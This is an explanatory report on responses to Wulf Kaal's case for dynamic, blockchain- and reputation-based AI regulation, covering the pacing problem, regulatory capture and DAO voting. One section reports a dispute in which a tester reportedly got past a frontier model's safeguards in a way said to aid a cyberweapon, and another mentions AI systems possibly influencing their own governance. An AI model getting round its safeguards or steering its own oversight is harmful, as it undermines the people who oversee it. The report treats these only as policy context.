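# Responses to and criticisms of Wulf Kaal's case for dynamic and decentralized AI regulation

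## What did Kaal propose, and who has responded?

Wulf Kaal is a law professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minneapolis who writes on the regulation of finance, blockchains and artificial intelligence. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he worked as a banking associate at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore in New York and in the securities division of Goldman Sachs in London before he began teaching. Many of his early articles are about hedge funds and bank capital. His online index, *Blockchain Governance, DAOs, & the Future of Regulation*, lists 121 papers in twelve research domains. In several 2024 papers, he proposed that blockchain communities could govern AI.

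That proposal rests on an argument Kaal developed over roughly a decade. He argues that law is losing its ability to react to innovation, so regulators should rely less on fixed rules and take in data continuously. In his view, blockchain organizations, whose members keep judging one another's work, can supply that feedback. A reader can accept any one of these claims without the next, and many people who think law is slow would not want a blockchain organization to shape AI policy.

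### Why Kaal thinks law falls behind

Kaal starts from the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law and regulation can respond. In *Dynamic Regulation for Innovation* (2016), he wrote that a large consensus in the literature supports this claim. He gave the reasons at more length in a post for the Oxford law faculty's blog, *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, where he argued that science and technology are speeding up while American federal and state agencies have become slower at making rules.

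Some of the causes are political. A divided two-party legislature passes few laws, its members disagree about how to update old statutes, and they often act only in response to a crisis. Other causes come from administrative law. Agencies must now meet heavier legal and evidentiary burdens before they can issue a rule. According to Kaal, formal rulemaking takes so long that a rule about a new product is often obsolete before the agency finishes it.

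His deeper objection is to treating rules as permanent. Regulators mostly wait for something to go wrong, collect the facts, and then write a rule that they treat as the best permanent solution, but Kaal thinks no rule can stay optimal for long in a complex and fast-changing economy. If he is right, a better-staffed agency would produce the wrong sort of rule more quickly. Kaal hedges some of this in the post, where he writes of "some consensus" on the growing burdens and "some evidence" that governments mostly regulate after the fact. In the chapter, he refers to a large consensus.

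In *Regulation Tomorrow* (2017), Kaal and the legal scholars Mark Fenwick and Erik Vermeulen restated the problem from the regulator's point of view. A regulator who lacks facts about a new technology seems to face a choice between acting recklessly and doing nothing. Regulators usually choose caution, and the three are concerned that new products reach the market late as a result. This matters for the later work on AI because much of the worry about AI is about harms that slow law would fail to prevent, whereas the 2017 work was mainly concerned with innovators held back by slow law. The same diagnosis can apply to both problems, but a remedy that gets products to market sooner may not stop dangerous ones.

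### Rules that take in data

Kaal proposes dynamic regulation, his term for rules that adjust continuously to incoming information instead of waiting for periodic rulemaking. He took the idea from finance, where he was writing about it by 2013. One of his recurring examples is contingent capital, which is bank debt that converts into shares or is written down once the bank's condition crosses a preset trigger. Because the contract already contains the adjustment, nobody has to pass a new rule when the bank gets into trouble.

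In the blog post's looser version, rule-makers get clues from data, preferably on investment in start-ups, about what to regulate, when, and to a certain extent how. A human regulator still reads the data and decides. So "dynamic" in Kaal's work can mean either that a rule changes automatically when a number changes or that an official is better informed. The second idea is much easier to accept than the first and differs much less from what agencies already do.

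### From live data to blockchain communities

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, designed so that no party can alter it alone. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that executes its terms automatically, for instance by releasing a payment once a vote passes. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions and holds assets through smart contracts. Werbach, Micheler and Kremer (2026), in *Foundations of Decentralized Organizations*, describe the usual DAO as one with no board or officers, in which people who hold the organization's tokens vote on proposals and smart contracts carry out their decisions.

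Kaal's version changes who gets the votes by tying influence to a reputation score. Members earn reputation through contributions that other members have judged, and it is not openly for sale. When members judge a piece of work, they stake some of their reputation and gain or lose by the result. These judgments provide the feedback, because each one adds information about the work and slightly changes how much say each member has next time.

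He applied this to AI in *AI Governance Via Web3 Reputation System*. He posted the paper to the working-paper repository SSRN in August 2024, and the *Stanford Journal of Blockchain Law & Policy* published it in January 2025. "Web3" is a loose name for internet services built on blockchains. Combining his earlier work, he argues that conventional regulation cannot keep pace with AI, and that a blockchain community whose members earn reputation could govern it by adjusting as the technology changes.

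Kaal was working on these mechanisms well before he applied them to AI regulation. His publication list includes a 2018 working paper, with Craig Calcaterra and Vlad Andrei, on measuring reputation in anonymous decentralized systems. In 2022 and 2023 he published papers on how DAOs could improve charitable giving, open-source code review and venture capital. Reusing a general-purpose tool is reasonable, but a wasted grant or a sloppy code review usually causes a limited loss that someone can put right, so applying the tool to AI needs a further argument.

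### ETHOS, the nearest thing to a follow-up

The clearest uptake of the AI paper came within four months. In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) proposed ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), a scheme for governing AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals and act with little supervision. Two of the five authors gave a DAO as their affiliation, so this response comes from people who already favored the technology.

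They cite Kaal once, near the end, where they place their own work in a new field called "Decentralized AI Governance". They do not discuss his argument, but their design closely resembles his in its use of DAOs, reputation scores that members earn through reliable participation, and oversight that adjusts to live data. They cite other authors for DAOs, weighted voting and smart contracts, and nobody in particular for reputation scores. They also name other founders, crediting Gabriel Montes and Ben Goertzel as pioneers of decentralized AI and M. V. Krishnamoorthy with helping to establish the study of AI governance through blockchain. They may have taken more from Kaal than the field's name, but their citations do not show it.

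ETHOS turns a general idea into something like a procedure. Each agent enters a global registry and receives a digital identity that holds its audit results and risk classification. The classification depends on how independently the agent acts, how complex its decisions are, how far it adapts, and how much damage or good it can do. Services called oracles then bring outside data, such as performance logs and user feedback, onto the blockchain. Validators stake tokens and check that data against other sources. If a majority of them approve it, smart contracts compare it with preset benchmarks and can move the agent to another tier, impose a penalty, freeze its deployment or pass the matter to a human. A DAO that includes governments, developers, auditors and users votes on the benchmarks.

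This is dynamic regulation in the strong sense, in that the agent's legal burden changes with the numbers. Chaffer and colleagues model the tiers on the EU's AI Act.

| Tier | Examples | Oversight | Liability and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare agents, mass surveillance, manipulative systems | Complete ban, severe penalties | None needed if the ban holds |
| High | Medical diagnosis, judicial AI, financial management | Strict oversight, frequent audits, continuous monitoring | Registration as a legal entity, compulsory insurance |
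| Moderate | Workplace tools, educational AI, customer service | User disclosure, privacy compliance, bias checks, periodic audits | Operator accountable, compulsory insurance |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, smart devices | Self-certification | Operator generally liable, optional insurance |

The insurance is meant to compensate victims and to change behavior, since safer systems would have lower premiums. Chaffer and colleagues would extend it to consumers, so that someone whose AI assistant mistakenly makes a large transfer could recover the loss.

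Their abstract presents AI-specific legal entities as part of the framework, but they are more tentative in the body of the paper. There they describe a limited legal status, similar to a company's, under which a highly autonomous system could itself be liable for damage. They then call the implications worrisome, decline to endorse applying the idea immediately, and say that accountability lies first with developers and operators. That retreat seems sensible, because making a system liable for its own damage could shield the firm that built it.

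A ban with severe penalties, a duty to insure and a new kind of legal person ordinarily require legislation. ETHOS moves the monitoring and much of the decision-making onto a blockchain, but it still seems to need a state that can compel developers to register, because the maker of a surveillance system, for example, would probably not volunteer.

ETHOS acknowledges substantial limits. Many agents may not fit a single tier, especially when they work in swarms. Global agreement on ethical principles may never come, which would leave adoption uneven. Some of the components may prove incompatible in practice. Nobody had tested any of the proposal, and the paper, which describes itself as a conceptual exploration, says its real-world applicability remains an open question without empirical validation. It suggests pilots in particular industries, such as finance. ETHOS shows that other people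 find Kaal's approach attractive and can fill in many of the parts, but it provides no evidence that the approach works.

### Who cites Kaal, and who does not

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026), a later paper on a related topic, does not cite Kaal. It cites two other papers by Chaffer, along with standard works on the difficulty of keeping law up to date with technology, on agency costs (the losses that arise when someone acting for others pursues their own interests) and on blockchain as a form of regulation. Kaal has written about these subjects for years. However, two papers are a small sample, and not citing Kaal is different from criticizing him.

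Hu and Rong's argument bears on Kaal's, although they do not name him. They observe that every major framework for governing AI assumes an identifiable developer or operator whom the law can compel. That assumption can fail when AI runs on decentralized infrastructure. There may be no identifiable person to hold responsible, which they call the accountability gap, or there may be one who has no power to change or stop the system, which they call the incapacitation gap. They illustrate the second gap with Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency payments and that kept running after one of its founders was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

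Like Kaal, Hu and Rong want to build governance into the technical protocol. But they require that people be able to see how the protocol works and contest it, that it have some democratic authorization, and that it not put people under anyone's arbitrary power. They also see decentralization as the source of the difficulty rather than, as Kaal does, the solution.

Hu and Rong's position contrasts most sharply with what Kaal (2020) wrote in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* about the legal status of DAOs. Registering a DAO under an existing legal framework typically requires a representative in that jurisdiction. In his view, a representative centralizes the organization, and a centralized DAO has failed as a concept. He wanted a jurisdiction that would grant limited liability, require no representative, and accept that it could not capture the organization. The two positions do not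 directly conflict, because Kaal was writing about business organizations and Hu and Rong about AI systems. But an organization with no representative is very close to what Hu and Rong mean by an accountability gap, and if such an organization governed AI, someone would have to specify whom an injured person could sue. Kaal did acknowledge the related risk that a court might label a DAO a partnership, making each member liable for all its debts. He also acknowledged that software bugs were still causing security flaws.

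Kaal's more recent work seems more favorable to ordinary legal institutions. In January 2026 he and Andreas Furrer published a paper on a Universal Digital Law Codex, which would integrate new technology into existing legal systems. This differs from his 2020 position, but he could hold both views, since a codex for digital law and the legal form of a DAO are fairly different subjects. No published reply by Kaal to critics of the AI paper has turned up.

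He may have little to reply to, because very little of the criticism that bears on his proposals names him. Most of it addresses claims he shares with other writers, about slow law or about voting in DAOs. The exchanges by name in Kaal's publication list are older, and in them he comments on someone else's work. In 2013 he published a response to a Professor McDonnell on cycles in financial regulation, and in 2016 one to a Professor Schwarcz on excessive corporate risk-taking. In both titles, he proposes dynamic regulation as the remedy.

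## Is law too slow, and would dynamic rules be captured?

### Venture capital as a warning signal

Kaal's most concrete version of dynamic regulation uses figures on investment in start-ups. In his post for the Oxford blog, he reasons that start-ups are usually the firms that challenge existing rules, so investment in them should show early on which rules will be challenged. Regulators could get the figures from commercial databases such as CB Insights, PitchBook and Mattermark, which already track private funding deals.

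Kaal expects investment data to predict the next "big thing", and he treats heavy investment as a proxy for the need to regulate. A regulator would use the data to list the technologies that deserve attention and would ignore those unlikely to reach the market. It would also look at what type of firm was attracting money to decide how broadly to define the technology. Someone would still have to work out what the rule should require.

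Kaal's evidence is a record of American venture capital between 2005 and 2015, covering more than 77,000 deals in which over 35,000 companies raised money. He argues that such data can give regulators feedback on innovation trends and the associated risks, and can help them time their rules. But a deal mainly reflects an investor's hope of profit. To show that funding also predicts the need for regulation, someone would have to check whether the technologies that drew the most money in, say, 2008 later did more harm than those that drew little. Kaal's post reports no such test.

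A made-up case shows why the test matters. One company raises $300 million for software that schedules meetings. Three people download a free AI model, spend a few thousand dollars retraining it to break into hospital computers, and never approach an investor. A regulator who ranks technologies by funding would put the scheduling software at the top and miss the hacking tool. Funding roughly tracks how large a market investors expect, but danger also depends on what the product can do to people. Funding still has some value as a signal, because a well-funded product may reach millions of users quickly, and even a modest fault could then cause substantial harm in total. The signal should work best for risks that grow with sales and worst for harm that a few people can cause with little money.

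Funding also reacts to regulation. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, which is not about Kaal's proposal, compared venture deals in Europe and the United States around the introduction of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. In the European industries most exposed to the law, financing rounds with American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent relative to the comparison groups. A regulator watching those figures could easily mistake investors' wariness of the new law for fading interest in a technology.

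According to Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, the EU's Chips Act already lists venture capital flows among its performance indicators. That seems sensible because the Act is meant to build up an industry, and investment is a fairly direct measure of an industry's growth, though a much less direct measure of danger.

Even people who favor forecasting expect less from it than Kaal does, who writes that investment data permits accurate predictions. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, wants governments to scan routinely for new technologies. But in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, Ahern (2025) compares the work to panning for gold, with a great deal of sifting for each find worth following up. Ahern adds that the most credible response is often only to keep watching for the time being.

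### Is law actually behind?

The investment proposal assumes that law is losing a race with technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, questioned the race metaphor several years before Kaal began publishing on dynamic regulation, so the criticism applies to his claim without naming him. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) observed that the metaphor treats law and technology as two things, each at a measurable stage of progress, and that nobody had explained why they should be thought of that way.

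A related objection is that the pacing problem rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adjust. Kaminski's *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (2023), which discusses the general question and not Kaal, attributes the disruption of law more to the social use of technology than to technology itself. Kaal's wording leans toward determinism, as when he writes that the exponential growth of technology drives changes in the environment for rules. But people decide what to fund, sell and use, and patent law, company law and liability law already influence those decisions, so regulators can do more than try to move faster. Kaal partly concedes this by looking at investment data, which would be useless as an early signal if investors had no influence on which technologies arrive.

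The most useful part of Bennett Moses's article separates four complaints that people tend to lump together as "law is behind". Sometimes a technology needs a special law, as railroads did when they endangered workers and nearby communities. Sometimes it is unclear how existing law applies, as when businesses began using computers in the mid-twentieth century and lawyers asked whether courts could admit printouts as evidence. Other rules cover too much or too little because their drafters did not foresee a new practice, and a few rest on a premise that is no longer true.

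These problems call for different remedies. A judge can decide whether a printout counts as evidence without waiting for a statute, while a ban on a whole technology usually needs a legislature. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, it may be unclear who is liable, but the answer depends largely on how existing negligence and product liability law applies. A continuously changing AI rule might just give the court more to interpret. Bennett Moses still thinks new technologies cause legal problems that clever drafting cannot prevent, so courts, agencies and law reform bodies have to share the work of keeping the law fair as technology changes.

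Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes much further and argues that however fast technology moves, the law "must not chase it". Contract, tort and criminal law are already available for AI, and judges can extend them one case at a time. Dickinson and Kaal both think that alarm drives a good deal of legislation, that agencies struggle to revise old rules, and that early rules go stale. Kaal concludes that rules should change continuously, while Dickinson concludes that legislators should write fewer of them. One of Dickinson's reasons is that officials cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good rules would require. Investment data would supply a little of that knowledge, but only the part that investors know and care about. Dickinson's remedy has a serious drawback, because a tort suit normally comes after somebody has been hurt.

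Law is also sometimes slow because somebody wants the delay. Several of the causes Kaal gives for slow law, such as partisan gridlock, are political and would slow it down even if technology did not change. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, point out that not acting is itself a decision that shapes society. They describe how the European Commission announced a revision of the EU's AI Act before the Act had fully come into force, reportedly under pressure from the Trump administration to go easier on large American companies. Better data on start-ups would not have settled that dispute.

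Still, several recent writers who know these objections find fixed AI rules inadequate, and they offer better evidence than the race metaphor. Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, checked eight EU digital laws against fourteen criteria of adaptability. About three quarters of the laws require someone to collect data on their effects. Only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large online platforms. Six of the laws contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make a review optional, and under all eight only the European Commission can start a revision. Where the laws set a review cycle, it is typically three to five years. Schrepel concludes that the EU can detect problems but often cannot respond to them.

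The drafting of the AI Act supports this. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, recall that general-purpose models took off while the law was still under negotiation and did not fit its original risk tiers. Legislators had to add a section for them, which they could do only because the law had not yet passed. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Reuel and Undheim note that a better training method could produce an equally capable model with less computation, and that companies could train just under the threshold. They also criticize the Act for having no provision for revising the figure, but Article 51 does let the Commission amend it.

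The pacing problem seems real for detailed technical rules but much weaker as a claim about law in general. Schrepel's remedy fits the narrower claim because it would keep liability and fundamental rights in stable legislation and put technical thresholds in instruments that officials can change quickly. Dickinson warns that early statutes protect established firms, but Ahern notes that leaving old rules in place can also favor them.

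### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access by any foreign national to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Both sides signaled that they wanted to settle the dispute quickly.

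The Commerce Department had not published its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the export control regulations. These let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the usual public notice and comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

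This counts against the claim that government cannot keep up. Kaal's explanation of slow law is mainly about formal rulemaking, and here officials had a way around it. But this is only one case, and telling a company to switch something off is far simpler than writing a rule about how to build it safely. The order also came after the models' release, so it was fast but not anticipatory. Still, it suggests that only particular procedures are slow, and that officials can sometimes avoid them if they want to.

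They acted quickly but with less accountability. The two sides disagreed about what had happened. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow workaround that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Commerce had published no standard that outsiders could use to judge the dispute, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, so it was hard to rule out a grudge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary".

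The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats the regulations as a strained fit. An executive order on AI from the same month provided for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models and avoided mandatory licensing, which an article in Just Security argued the administration could not lawfully have imposed without a statute. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

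Notice-and-comment rulemaking would have taken months at least. It would also have required the Commerce Department to state how dangerous a model must be before the government may stop it, and to respond to objections. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and a process for such decisions. The government could then still issue orders quickly, as long as the criteria were set beforehand.

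### How adaptive rules invite capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or rule-making body is steered by the parties it is meant to regulate. It can happen under any system, but adaptive regulation, the broader category of regimes designed to be revised as evidence arrives, creates some additional opportunities for it.

When rules follow the evidence, whoever produces the evidence gains influence over the rules, and in AI that is mostly the companies. Reuel and Undheim observe that firms with their own interests hold most of the state-of-the-art knowledge, partly because academics cannot afford the computing power. Expert knowledge can also go out of date within months, so a regulator has to keep going back to the firms for updates. Even in the Anthropic case, the warning reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

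Kaal's financial work has the same dependence. In a 2013 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Addressing the Regulatory Sine Curve*, he recommended drawing on deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold back charges while a company meets set conditions, and on similar settlements called corporate integrity agreements. He argued that these give regulators information about individual firms that they could not otherwise get, which they can use to judge whether a whole market segment needs new rules. The information may well be valuable, but a company trying to avoid prosecution has strong reasons to choose carefully what it discloses, and its lawyers would then influence how regulators see the whole market. Venture capital data is better in this respect, because a regulator can get it without asking the companies under scrutiny.

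Frequent revision adds to the risk of capture. Suppose an agency reconsiders its safety thresholds every three months. A large developer can assign a permanent team to each round, with engineers to draft technical comments and lawyers to follow the changes. A patients' group or a small start-up might manage one round a year. The thresholds could then drift toward what suits the large developer, even without bribery or threats. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Julie Cohen's finding that newer regulatory models have tended to be opaque to outsiders and "highly prone to capture". Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review when a preset threshold is met. This would help them get an issue onto the agenda, but they would still need the staff to argue it through.

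The ordinary checks also get weaker as rules change faster. Outsiders learn of a coming change through public notice, and courts rely on the written record to review it. If the agency shortens the notice period, fewer people can respond, and if it revises the rule again before a court hears the case, the ruling may come too late to matter. A company that spent heavily to comply with a rule in March may face different requirements in June, and a rich company can absorb that cost more easily than a poor one. Reuel and Undheim accept part of this tradeoff between speed and oversight when they suggest a shorter approval process for new requirements that expert committees recommend.

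They are candid about the dangers. Their paper concerns adaptive governance in general, not Kaal's version, and it lists four risks.

| Risk | How it arises | Remedy Reuel and Undheim suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient oversight | Rapid changes leave loopholes | Several layers of oversight, impact reviews by outside boards, advisory committees |
| Insufficient depth | Speed crowds out analysis | Set periods for deeper study and public consultation |
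| Regulatory uncertainty | Policies change often or enforcement is inconsistent | Pilot programs, published timetables and reasons, regular review dates, transition periods in which old and new rules both count |
| Regulatory capture | Industry interests get too much weight, and AI systems might one day exert influence themselves | No specific remedy; they call for work across disciplines |

Most of these remedies, such as outside reviews, consultation periods and overlapping rules, take time, so an adaptive regime that includes them may be only somewhat faster than the one it replaces. It could still be worth adopting. The entry on capture is weak because Reuel and Undheim soon move from corporate influence to the speculative question of whether an AI could take part in governing itself. They make better suggestions elsewhere in the paper, where they propose to seat the expert committees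 inside government with permanent officials, require companies to register AI incidents, and give independent researchers public money and computing power to assess risks. The last would do the most against capture because it would reduce the regulator's dependence on the companies.

Kaal discusses capture mainly as a fault of the present system. Writing about finance in 2013, he described how small, well-organized groups such as the financial industry usually dominate scattered ones such as ordinary investors. A crisis briefly reverses this and Congress passes strict rules, but the industry gets them loosened once the public loses interest. His examples come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that followed the corporate accounting scandals of the early 2000s. One section bans public companies from lending to their directors and officers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission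 never issued an interpretation of the ban and went along with a memorandum from a group of law firms. Another section requires outside auditors to vouch for a company's internal controls, but Congress later exempted the smallest companies.

These examples fairly answer anyone who thinks that fixed rules resist lobbying. Kaal presents dynamic regulation as a supplement that would tighten oversight as danger grows, before a crisis, and automatic triggers could help with that. A bank that has issued contingent capital cannot lobby its way out of the conversion once its condition crosses the threshold. Its lobbyists would have to act earlier, to influence where the threshold is set and how the bank's condition is measured. Banks have capital ratios that regulators have argued over for decades. No comparable number exists for how dangerous an AI model is, so the choice of measure would be much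 more open to argument, and the developers would know the most about it.

Kaal says less about accountability. Because he meant dynamic elements to supplement the existing framework, ordinary notice and judicial review could continue for the main rules. But the search for this report found nothing by Kaal that explains who would set the triggers for AI, who would audit the data, or how an outsider could challenge an automatic change. It also found no reply to the charge that dynamic rules would themselves be easy to capture. Two of his former co-authors applied the idea to AI without him, and they describe regulators who hope to use AI innovation for regional economic growth (Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci 2024, *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence*). Officials with that goal already have a reason to share the industry's view. Kaal's blockchain proposal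 would instead have a community do much of the judging, and the main capture risk would then come from the members with the most reputation.

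## Can blockchain voting and reputation govern fairly?

If a blockchain community is to judge AI systems, outsiders need a reason to trust its members. Kaal offers one in his earlier work on companies, where he argues that code leaves nobody room to cheat. He was writing about the agency costs between shareholders and managers, which audits, independent directors and bonus schemes only partly reduce.

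In a 2019 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Blockchain-Based Corporate Governance*, Kaal wrote that smart contracts could coordinate agency relationships at zero agency cost and "near error free". He repeated the claim in *Decentralized Corporate Governance via Blockchain Technology* (2020), writing that an agency relationship under a smart contract runs "without any possibility of opportunistic behavior".

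This is plausible for a narrow task. If a contract releases a grant once 60 percent of the members approve it, no treasurer can withhold the money or divert it to a relative. But people mostly hire agents for their judgment, and somebody still has to decide whether, say, a safety audit was thorough, because a contract cannot detect that.

Kaal's own example of an organization without agents is The DAO, which launched on the Ethereum blockchain in May 2016 with no directors, managers or employees. In June an attacker stole funds by exploiting a flaw in its code, which ran exactly as written. Ethereum's users then altered the blockchain to undo the theft, while a minority who objected kept the old version going as Ethereum Classic. People therefore had to decide whose losses justified breaking the rule that code is final.

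Kaal also relies on transparency, since anyone can inspect a smart contract's terms. But few people can read code, and most rely on a plain-English description. Gandorfer and Micheler (2025), in *Decentralized Organizations*, cite work by Cohney and colleagues, who compared the promises made in 50 blockchain fundraisers with the code and found significant discrepancies. *Mind the Gap* (2026) deals with attacks that use a similar gap inside a DAO, where voters authorize opportunism themselves by approving a proposal whose code doesn't match its description.

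Kaal concedes in both texts that the code needs upgrades as circumstances change, and that without them the savings in agency costs will not last. But people have to write and approve each upgrade, and those people have the discretion that the code was supposed to remove.

### Founders, large holders and delegates

Tse (2020), in *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations and the Corporate Form*, accepts that smart contracts limit some kinds of self-dealing but argues that enthusiasts oversimplify the benefits of DAOs. The paper, which began as a law student's dissertation in Wellington, cites Kaal in several footnotes, including one for the claim that token holders escape the agency problem shareholders face. Elsewhere Tse uses Kaal's criticisms of company boards, so the two disagree more about the solution than about the problems with corporate governance.

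The argument is strongest when it addresses a DAO's founders. A small team nearly always writes the first code, chooses the voting rules and keeps a large block of tokens. Members who say they trust the code are trusting that team's competence and honesty. Members can vote to change the rules later, but only through the founders' procedure, which typically requires a supermajority for major changes.

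Large holders can become agents too. Most DAOs weight votes by the number of tradable tokens each member holds. A majority could vote to pay token holders now and leave too little for research the organization needs later. Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the Tezos blockchain, replies that a takeover would defeat itself because a token is valuable only while a broad community uses it. Tse thinks this may restrain someone with 80 percent of the tokens but leaves plenty of room for abuse by people with smaller shares. This seems right, because a holder with 30 percent can often win a low-turnout vote without driving other users away.

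Most DAO members have little reason to study proposals, because doing so takes time and one small vote rarely changes the result. Some DAOs let members delegate their votes and take them back at any time. But as Tse points out, a member who did not understand an issue well enough to vote on it will also struggle to tell whether the delegate has misused the vote.

### What DAO votes look like in practice

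Gandorfer and Micheler conclude that autonomy and decentralization are primarily aspirations, which DAOs have achieved to varying degrees. They describe how hierarchy returns when founders control the early design, elected councils act somewhat like boards, and shared wallets release the organization's money only when certain people sign. They cite Kaal as a source, not as an opponent, for his finding that many of the 50 DAOs he analyzed had centralized features.

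According to *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024), more than 13,000 DAOs held about $24.5 billion in 2024, and 11.1 million holders had voting tokens. Researchers often measure how concentrated these tokens are with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone holds the same amount to 1 when one account holds everything. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of accounts that together control a majority. If a DAO has 10,000 members and a Nakamoto coefficient of 8, eight accounts can decide anything that needs a simple majority.

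*A Longitudinal Analysis of DAO Decentralization*, a student paper, calculated both figures for 33 DAOs over time. The DAOs typically stayed highly unequal and grew more centralized, whatever kind of application they governed. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) found that members with more tokens vote more actively, so the votes cast are probably more concentrated than the tokens. Three token-based DAOs (Compound, BitDAO and BanklessDAO) gradually became less decentralized, while Proof of Humanity, which gives each person one vote, became more decentralized.

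Gandorfer and Micheler report that Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer found "extreme centralisation" in three prominent DAOs, but that the largest delegates rarely used their full voting power and often sided with smaller holders. This is reassuring about past votes, but less so about a future vote in which the large holders have a lot to lose.

Turnout is also often low. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) list low participation and concentrated token ownership among the main challenges for DAOs in *Slaying the Dragon*. But Tse reports turnout above 80 percent for one set of changes to Tezos. Tezos holders can delegate their votes to operators called bakers, so this figure does not mean that most holders read the proposals.

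Account data should also carry a wide margin of error. An exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers in one account, which makes a DAO look more concentrated than it is. A rich person may also spread tokens over fifty accounts, which makes the DAO look less concentrated. Samples of three or 33 are small compared with 13,000, and they are less representative if researchers mostly pick well-known cases.

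### Kaal's answer: reputation that members cannot sell

Nearly all of this evidence concerns votes that people can buy, which Kaal agrees are a problem. His 2020 monograph has a chapter on governance shortcomings in DAOs, covering centralized features of The DAO, poor incentives and missing default rules. It says that workable governance solutions are still largely lacking, and a 2021 monograph has a chapter titled "DAO Limitations". Kaal prefers voting weighted by reputation. *The metagovernance trilemma across decentralized autonomous organizations* (Weidener et al., 2026) reports that his 2021 paper on a "DAO of DAOs" recommends making reputation non-transferable to curb capture.

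This is Kaal's strongest available reply to the critics of token voting, because their figures do not cover systems in which nobody can simply buy votes. Much then depends on how members earn reputation, which they do through validation pools, where they cast staked votes on one another's work.

Developers have written a detailed specification of such a pool. They based it on a 2018 paper by Craig Calcaterra, who was Kaal's co-author on another reputation paper that year. They credit Calcaterra and not Kaal, so Kaal might choose different details for AI, but the central idea is the same. A pool works like this:

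1. A worker posts evidence of finished work, and a program opens a pool on it, usually with the customer's fee attached.
2. The program issues new reputation in proportion to the fee. It stakes half for the work and half against.
3. Members stake their own reputation for or against until time runs out.
4. The program checks that members staked enough for the vote to count, for example a tenth of all reputation. It also checks whether the share in favor reaches the threshold for approval.
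5. If the work passes, its author receives the new reputation staked in its favor. Losing members forfeit a preset percentage of their stakes, which the program either destroys or divides among the winners.
6. All members share the fee in proportion to their reputation.

Workers get a share of future fees instead of a wage, which should encourage members to care about the organization's future. Influence shifts from careless judges to careful ones if the majority is usually right.

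### How one close vote could shift control

Suppose the members hold 1,000 units of reputation. A faction with 260 units stakes all of it in favor of a colleague's work, members with 240 units stake all of theirs against, and the holders of the other 500 abstain. Assume that a simple majority wins, that the losers forfeit their whole stake to the winners, and that the program issues no new reputation. By winning this one vote 52 to 48, the faction goes from 26 percent of all reputation to half. From then on nobody can outvote it, and it collects half of all fees.

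Kaal's general idea requires only that voters on the winning side gain reputation and those on the losing side lose it. The developers' specification allows the other assumptions but doesn't require them. Members can set the approval threshold and the percentage that losers forfeit, and a pool with no fee issues no new reputation. Settings other than the ones assumed here give very different results.

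| Rules | Faction's share afterwards |
|---|---|
| Simple majority, losers forfeit everything to the winners | 50% (500 of 1,000) |
| Same, but the program destroys the forfeited stakes | 34% (260 of 760) |
| Same, but losers forfeit only a tenth to the winners | 28% (284 of 1,000) |
| Approval needs two thirds, and the faction wants approval | 0%, because it falls short and forfeits its 260 |
| Approval needs two thirds, and the faction wants rejection | 50% (500 of 1,000) |

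The two-thirds rule is less of a safeguard than it looks. Work that falls short of two thirds is rejected, so a vote of 333 units for and 167 against would reject it, and the smaller group would take the stakes of a group nearly twice its size. Limiting the loss would protect minorities better, but it would also weaken the penalty meant to make members careful. Destroying the losing side's stakes would keep the penalty without rewarding the winners, which seems better if the worry is a faction trying to gain reputation.

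Higher turnout would also help. If holders of another 30 units had opposed the work under the original rules, the faction would have lost everything. New reputation would dilute the faction's share if it went to outsiders but strengthen the faction if it went to its colleague. The specification also lets a later post cite an earlier one negatively and take back reputation its author gained, but that post needs approval in a validation pool too, and by then the faction holds half the votes.

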